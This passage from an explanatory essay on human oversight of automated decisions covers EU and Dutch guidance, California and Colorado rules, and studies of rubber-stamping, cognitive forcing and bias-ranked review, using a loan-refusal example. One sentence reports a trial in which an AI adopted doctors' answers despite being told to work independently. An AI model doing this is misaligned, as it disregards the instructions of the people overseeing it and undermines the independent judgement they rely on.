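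The Dutch consultation is much more practical. Its questions for deployers include how many cases a reviewer handles each day, whether overriding the algorithm has bad consequences for her, and whether she has more information than it does. It recommends sitting with reviewers to see what their screens show. It also cites an Austrian ruling that a deployer must train and instruct its staff so that they don't accept a system's results uncritically. Honest answers to these questions would expose most rubber-stamping. But Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls the document a tool, not a checklist, and sets no pass mark. A deployer doesn't have to send anyone its answers unless a regulator asks.

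The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight. Two concern the technology, including the assumption that a system will hand unusual cases to a person. Seven concern how people and systems work together, including the assumptions that reviewers have the authority to decide and a workable way to override the system. The last three are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it, and want to.

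The EDPS also defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. A conscientious officer who read every file would still fail this standard if she introduced more mistakes than she corrected. A deployer could show that it met the standard only with evidence about results, not with signatures or training certificates. However, the EDPS says it is not offering a legal interpretation, so a bank that failed the standard would not necessarily breach Article 22.

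The supervisor's 2026 checklist turns some of these ideas into things that an auditor could verify. It includes:

- a maximum workload for each shift;
- measures of how often reviewers detect errors and how often they override;
- regular tests with planted anomalies, with records of how accurately and quickly reviewers respond;
- occasional decisions without the system's help;
- audits of a sample of decisions, for example 10 per cent, covering both favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

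Some of these items are easy to satisfy on paper. The checklist gives no figure for the maximum workload, so an institution with a limit of 400 cases could meet that item. The tests with planted anomalies are harder to fake if someone outside the team sees the results. But the EDPS wrote the checklist for EU institutions to assess themselves, and says it is not a formal test of compliance.

### When a token reviewer is worse than none

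This distinction matters a great deal to the nurse because Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated. The table uses the earlier figures for her bank, which refuses 3,000 applications a month.

| How the bank handles refusals | Staff hours a month | Does Article 22 give the nurse a right to a review? |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses, and an officer reviews the 2 per cent who ask | 10 | Yes |
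| An officer spends 72 seconds on every refusal | 60 | Not if the bank persuades the regulator that the officer's role is real |
| An officer spends ten minutes on every refusal | 500 | No |

An officer who spends 72 seconds on the nurse's file will probably miss the repaid debt. If nobody challenges the bank's account of the officer's role, the nurse also loses her right under Article 22 to have someone look at the decision again. She would have been better off if the bank had used no officer.

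The bank is spending 60 hours of staff time instead of ten to get an exemption. Spending 500 hours would not get it a better one unless a regulator was likely to check. Regulators sometimes do, as the fine on Uber showed, but that case took six years.

California is about to create a similar incentive through privacy regulations separate from the SB 947 law on dismissals. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the regulations apply from 1 January 2027 to systems that make significant decisions without human involvement. A business that uses such a system must give notice beforehand and, with some exceptions, offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The business avoids these requirements if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change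 the decision.

In principle, a signature alone does not meet this definition. A bank could teach its officers what the scores mean in an afternoon, put the whole file on their screens and write their authority into the job description. It is much harder to establish whether an officer then analyses anything in 72 seconds. CCIA (2026), a lobby group for technology companies, nevertheless cited California's threshold as a model when it asked Colorado to narrow its own law.

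### Colorado presumes that a visible score mattered

Colorado's attorney general took a different approach in the rules adopted on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. If a system produces a score, ranking or recommendation about a person, and the deployer looks at it before or while deciding, the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision. The deployer then has to prove otherwise if it wants to escape the act's duties. The evidence it can use includes showing that the person who decided:

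- independently reviewed substantial information other than the output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority and the expertise to carry out that review.

A decision that went against the output also counts as evidence. The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their scores. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it. The law firm Fisher Phillips, which Staney quotes, says that claiming a human made the final call is not a rebuttal by itself.

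The nurse's bank would have trouble meeting this test, because it would have to argue that an officer handling 400 files a day could review her finances independently in 72 seconds. The test is therefore much better than a rule that a bank can satisfy by entering a reviewer's name on a form. A determined deployer could still get around the test by attaching bank statements to each file, recording that the officer opened them and keeping a schedule that allows plenty of time but that nobody follows. None of the evidence Staney lists measures whether reviewers find mistakes, so a deployer whose reviewers are thorough but ineffective could pass.

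If the bank rebuts the presumption, the decision falls outside the act and the applicant loses her right to an explanation and a second review. A well-documented independent review can therefore exempt a Colorado bank, though an officer's mere presence does not. Applicants are still better off than under Article 22, because the bank has to show more before they lose any protection. The bank also has less reason to pretend that its reviews are independent, since failing to rebut the presumption is not itself a violation and the bank can comply by sending the notices and offering reviews.

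The attorney general had considered an even stricter test. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, one of two draft standards would have let employers rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output. The Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) also listed evidence that the decision-maker never saw the output. This is unusually good evidence, because a decision-maker cannot copy an output they have not seen. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), companies would find it easier to escape the act under the other draft standard, which gave weight to the decision-maker's authority. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, objected that the first standard could fail to account for the role of independent human judgement. The adopted list emphasises time, authority and expertise,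 and seems closer to the second standard.

The rules fill a gap in the act by setting deadlines for reviews on request. A deployer must confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in it. This prevents a deployer from having one system approve another's work, although an outsider would struggle to check whether a reviewer had consulted a chatbot. The rules also set out when companies can decline a review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). SIFMA had asked for permission to refuse reviews of high-volume decisions such as credit card denials, where reviewers are likely to have the least time for each case.

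Staney reports that the rules are not final and that a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

Colorado's act also leaves a way around the presumption, because it excludes systems that only summarise, organise or present information for a person to review, as long as they produce no score, recommendation or other inference. In the August notice, the attorney general proposed to treat any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference. A summary describing the nurse as unreliable would then count. A summary that accurately listed the old debt but left out her creditor's letter might not, and an officer with 72 seconds would be unlikely to look for the letter.

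## Which forms of review and which substitutes do better

A deployer that can't afford a ten-minute review of every file can still choose which files get one and what the reviewer sees. It can also spend the money on something other than routine review. There is less evidence on these choices than on how reviews fail, and much of it comes from students or public datasets.

### Ranking the cases

In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) proposes that reviewers start with the decisions most likely to be biased. Software scores each applicant twice, once as they are and once with their sex, race and age group changed to those of the favoured group. The gap between the two scores estimates how much those characteristics affected the score, and reviewers read the files with the largest gaps first.

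Barach had no access to a commercial hiring system, so the main test used Adult, a set of American census records that researchers often use to study fairness. A simple statistical model learned to predict who earned more than $50,000, and Barach treated a prediction of high income as advancing to the next stage of hiring. Barach counted a person as harmed if the model rejected them but would have accepted them if they had the favoured group's characteristics.

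By that definition, the model harmed 0.90 per cent of the 14,653 people in the test, or about 132. A reviewer who read the 5 per cent of files with the largest gaps, 733 in all, would find about 73 of the harmed people (55 per cent), compared with about eight (6 per cent) in a random 5 per cent. Reading the files of disadvantaged groups first was no better than choosing at random. Most of the gain came from the top 1 per cent of files, which contained half of the harmed people. Finding 80 per cent of them required reading the top 34 per cent.

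These figures are less impressive than they look, because Barach defines harm by the same double scoring that produces the ranking. A list of everyone the model rejected on the first scoring and accepted on the second would contain all 132 harmed people and nobody else. An employer with that list should probably stop the model from using sex and race, which would be cheaper than paying people to correct its decisions one by one. A harder test would be to have experts read the files independently and see whether they agree that the people at the top of the ranking lost out unfairly.

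The ranking also misses bias that enters through other facts about a person. When Barach reversed every decision that the double scoring had changed, women's chance of advancing rose from 8 to 45 per cent of men's. American regulators commonly treat anything below 80 per cent as a warning sign. The remaining gap came from education and working hours, which also differ between men and women in the data.

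A ranking by bias also doesn't help the nurse, whose problem is a false entry. Her bank could adapt the method by rescoring each refused application without its most damaging entry. If her score rose from 540 to 610, past the cut-off of 580, the officer would know that the refusal depended on the old debt and could check that first. Many genuine debts would produce the same jump, so the list of refusals to check might be long.

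### Giving the reviewer something to check

Court staff in Los Angeles County have much the same problem as the bank's officers. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a *default judgment*, a win without a contested hearing. Staff check the papers before the court rules. They receive up to 30,000 of these requests a year and spend about four minutes on each, although the papers average 55 pages.

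In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy up old debts. The court should have refused judgment outright in 4 per cent of them, for example because the debt was too old to sue over, and reduced the sum in 10 per cent. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had fatal defects, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the grounds the audit covered.

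The researchers then built an assistant from a language model and tested it with 66 law students. The assistant searches the papers for relevant passages, checks that each one appears there, and then gives a recommendation on whether the request meets a legal requirement, with links to the passages. The researchers randomly chose which students got the assistant. Students had 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes per case.

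| What students had to check | Correct without the assistant | Correct with it | Fall in errors | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 62% | 30% |
| Date of last payment and legal time limit | 78% | 88% | 47% | 34% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 48% | 31% |
| Sum requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 5% (could be chance) | 24% |

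Across all seven requirements, students with the assistant were 26 per cent faster. They gained most where they had to search many pages for an answer that was easy to confirm once found. They sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

The assistant helped mainly by reducing wrongful rejections. Of the 204 reviews in each group, 11 involved a request that the court should have refused outright. Unaided students caught eight of these and assisted students nine. But unaided students also wrongly rejected about 35 of the 193 other requests, while assisted students wrongly rejected about 17. Counting both kinds of error, a court that granted every request would have made only 11, fewer than either group. By the error formula, unaided review is worthwhile only if a wrongful judgment does more than four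 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, while assisted review is worthwhile if it does about twice as much. It seems plausible that a wrongful judgment is at least twice as harmful, because it can lead to deductions from someone's wages, while a creditor whose request is rejected can often fix its papers and ask again.

Colorado's ban on AI assistance in reviews that people request appears to rule out a tool like this one, so reviewers may have to find the right page without its help. But the assistant searches only the court file, and defendants respond in 6 per cent of the county's debt cases, so a receipt that proves payment will rarely be there.

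### Judging before seeing the output

*Cognitive forcing* designs make reviewers think before they accept an output, for example by asking them to record their own judgement first. Buçinca and Malaya (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people and found that people using them followed wrong advice less often than people who only received explanations. The designs helped most with people who enjoyed hard thinking. However, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that the designs also made people follow correct advice less often.

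*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports an experiment that showed both effects. In it, 150 people in Spain judged three mock criminal cases from witness statements. The supposed AI was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third.

| Share of participants who were right | Judged first | Saw the AI's assessment first |
|---|---|---|
| Case the AI got wrong, own judgement | 66% | 37% |
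| Same case, when confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 43% | 34% |
| Both cases the AI got right, own judgement | 35% | 63% |

People who had judged first lost much of the protection once they saw the wrong assessment, and the remaining gap between 43 and 34 per cent could be chance. A deployer that wants to keep the benefit might therefore send disagreements to a second person instead of asking the first reviewer to reconsider.

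Professionals seem to stick to their first judgement more firmly. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Those who made their own judgement before seeing the AI's findings agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their minds, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. They took no longer than those who saw its findings first. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but seeing its findings first improved their diagnoses only marginally, because they adopted its mistakes too. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* likewise reports that clinicians rarely abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's.

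Judging first does not reliably improve the final result either. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult an AI either before or after diagnosing written cases themselves. Doctors who consulted the AI first scored 85 per cent overall and the others 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance, but the AI-first group did clearly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Transcripts suggested that when doctors went first, the AI adopted their answers despite being told to work independently. A bank that wants two independent opinions would have to keep the officer's notes from the software, as well as the software's output from the officer. In another trial, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence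 of biased AI recommendations on those decisions.

Another approach is to give people part of the problem without showing them the AI's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17 points on questions the AI got right but made no reliable difference on those it got wrong. Having people answer sub-questions avoided this imbalance. A loan officer could answer "Do these statements show that she repaid the debt?" without seeing the 540.

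Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the system's answer probably makes most sense when the system is often wrong or the reviewer has evidence that it lacks. With a very accurate system, judging first is likely to add mistakes. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) notes that judging first also lets researchers measure how often people drop their own view for the system's. This makes it useful for detecting rubber-stamping.

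### Testing the review before relying on it

While the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, proposed testing whether human oversight works in each high-risk use, and giving reviewers feedback on their past decisions. An article in The Parliament Magazine made the proposal more specific by having companies run randomised trials as part of the conformity assessment, which a high-risk system must pass before it goes on sale. If people could not prevent a system's biases, nobody could use it in that form.

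In such a trial, a benefits agency might give the same files to two random groups of caseworkers and show its fraud flags to only one group. If the agency deliberately made some of the flags wrong, it would learn whether caseworkers notice the errors and how many correct flags they reject. Article 14 of the act as adopted requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, but it does not require a trial of whether people succeed in doing so.

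The main objection to a test before sale is that the vendor would choose the reviewers, train them and decide how many files they get. Good results in the trial might be a poor guide to how well a bank officer with 400 files a day would do. Each deployer would need to repeat the test with its own staff, and again after a major update to the system, which would be difficult for a small employer.

Before testing a review, a deployer also has to decide who should catch which errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for this and applies it to software that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. The software transcribes each answer before scoring it. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and those errors can lower an applicant's score.

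| Overseer | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | Sound quality and transcription errors for each applicant | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Technician | Shifts in scores between groups of applicants | Warn the others or stop the software |
| Compliance officer | Whether reported problems amount to unfairness | Stop the software and suggest repairs |

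Suppose an applicant says she "ran a ward of thirty beds" and the transcript reads "ran a word of dirty beds". The manager can catch this error by playing the recording, but only the technician, who sees hundreds of scores, can notice that applicants with her accent lose eight points on average.

When Gaube and colleagues filled in the template for this example, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem for the other to handle. It is useful to discover this before anyone applies for a job. But they don't show that organisations using the template make fewer mistakes, and they acknowledge that legal requirements for oversight are hard to turn into tests.

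### Appeals, deadlines, audits and liability

Review on request directs reviewers' time to people who think something is wrong, but few of them ask. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the American health-policy research group KFF, covers private health plans for people on Medicare. Insurers refused 4.1 million requests to approve care in advance, by no means all of them with software. Only 11.5 per cent of the refusals led to an appeal, but insurers at least partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those they reconsidered. About 380,000 refusals were therefore at least partly reversed, while 3.6 million went unchallenged. If a fifth of the unchallenged refusals were wrong, there would be almost twice as many uncorrected errors as reversals.

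These appeals went to the insurer that had refused the request. An outside reviewer has less reason to defend the first decision, and Michigan's judges and Britain's tribunals were willing to overturn first decisions. But outside review costs more, and it can't help people who never appeal.

Legislators could also make a refusal lapse automatically if the deployer misses its deadline for a review, much as American credit agencies must delete disputed entries they can't verify. This would stop deployers from benefiting from delay, but a short-staffed deployer might confirm hundreds of refusals unread on the last day. Automatic reversal also suits benefits better than loans, because an agency can restore a payment until it has an answer, whereas a bank that has to lend to someone who can't repay may harm the borrower as well as itself.

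Audits that compare results across groups can lead to fixes that help everyone, including people who never open their letters. But a group average doesn't show who was wrongly refused, and New York's experience suggests that employers may find reasons not to publish an audit.

Making deployers liable for wrong outcomes would let them choose how to prevent those outcomes. If the bank had to compensate wrongly refused applicants whether or not an officer had signed the file, it would have a reason to choose whatever prevented the most mistakes for the money. But the nurse would first have to discover the mistake and prove it, and her loss might be a few hundred euros in more expensive credit, too little to justify a lawsuit. Group claims partly solve this. In Mobley v. Workday, which Barach mentions, an American court gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group claim alleging age discrimination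 by screening software. A group claim needs a shared pattern, though, so it wouldn't cover a single false entry. Liability can also lead deployers to make the opposite mistake to avoid lawsuits. American mortgage lenders may have refused sound borrowers partly because they feared lawsuits over bad loans, and a lender that feared lawsuits over refusals might approve loans it shouldn't.

### One thousand hours, spent three ways

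Suppose an agency or lender refuses 15,000 people a year and has 1,000 reviewer hours. The comparison rests on these assumptions, some borrowed from the studies above and the rest invented:

- 4 per cent of the refusals, or 600, are wrong, the same share as the fatal defects in the Los Angeles audit.
- A brief look takes four minutes and catches 20 per cent of the mistakes.
- A careful reading takes 15 minutes and catches 70 per cent. There is time for 4,000 files, and the ranking puts 60 per cent of the wrong refusals among them.
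- A full appeal takes an hour and catches 90 per cent. Of the people wrongly refused, 11.5 per cent appeal, as do 2 per cent of the others.
- Every kind of reviewer overturns 1 per cent of the correct refusals they see.
- The file contains the evidence of every mistake, and all errors count equally.

| How the hours are spent | Files read | Wrong refusals among them | Corrected | Correct refusals overturned | Net gain |
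|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief look at every file | 15,000 | 600 | 120 | 144 | −24 |
| Careful reading of ranked files | 4,000 | 360 | 252 | 36 | 216 |
| Full appeals | 357 | 69 | 62 | 3 | 59 |

The brief look does slightly more harm than good. To match the ranked review, it would have to catch 60 per cent of the mistakes in four minutes, and the Los Angeles court caught none of the six fatal defects in its random sample. The appeals are accurate but use only 357 of the 1,000 hours because so few people ask. Changing one assumption at a time gives these net gains:

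| What changes | Brief look | Ranked files | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −24 | 216 | 59 |
| The ranking is no better than chance | −24 | 74 | 59 |
| Half of the wrongly refused people appeal | −24 | 216 | 267 |
| The file reveals only a fifth of the mistakes | −120 | 14 | 59 |

Good ranking helps a lot, but even a careful reading of 4,000 random files does better than a brief look at all 15,000. Whether ranked review or appeals do better depends on how many people appeal and where the evidence is. Appeals do better if more than about 41 per cent of wrongly refused people appeal. Even at the low Medicare appeal rate, they do better if the file reveals less than about 38 per cent of the mistakes, because appellants can bring the missing evidence, as the nurse did with her creditor's letter. The deployer therefore most needs to find out what kind of mistake its system usually makes.

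The deployer can also combine appeals with ranking. After the appeals, 643 hours remain, enough to read 2,572 ranked files carefully. If those files contain half of the remaining mistakes, the combined net gain is about 224, or about 74 if only a fifth of the mistakes can be seen in the file. In both cases, this is slightly more than either method achieves alone. The deployer could check how well the ranking works by reading a few hundred files from the bottom of the list.
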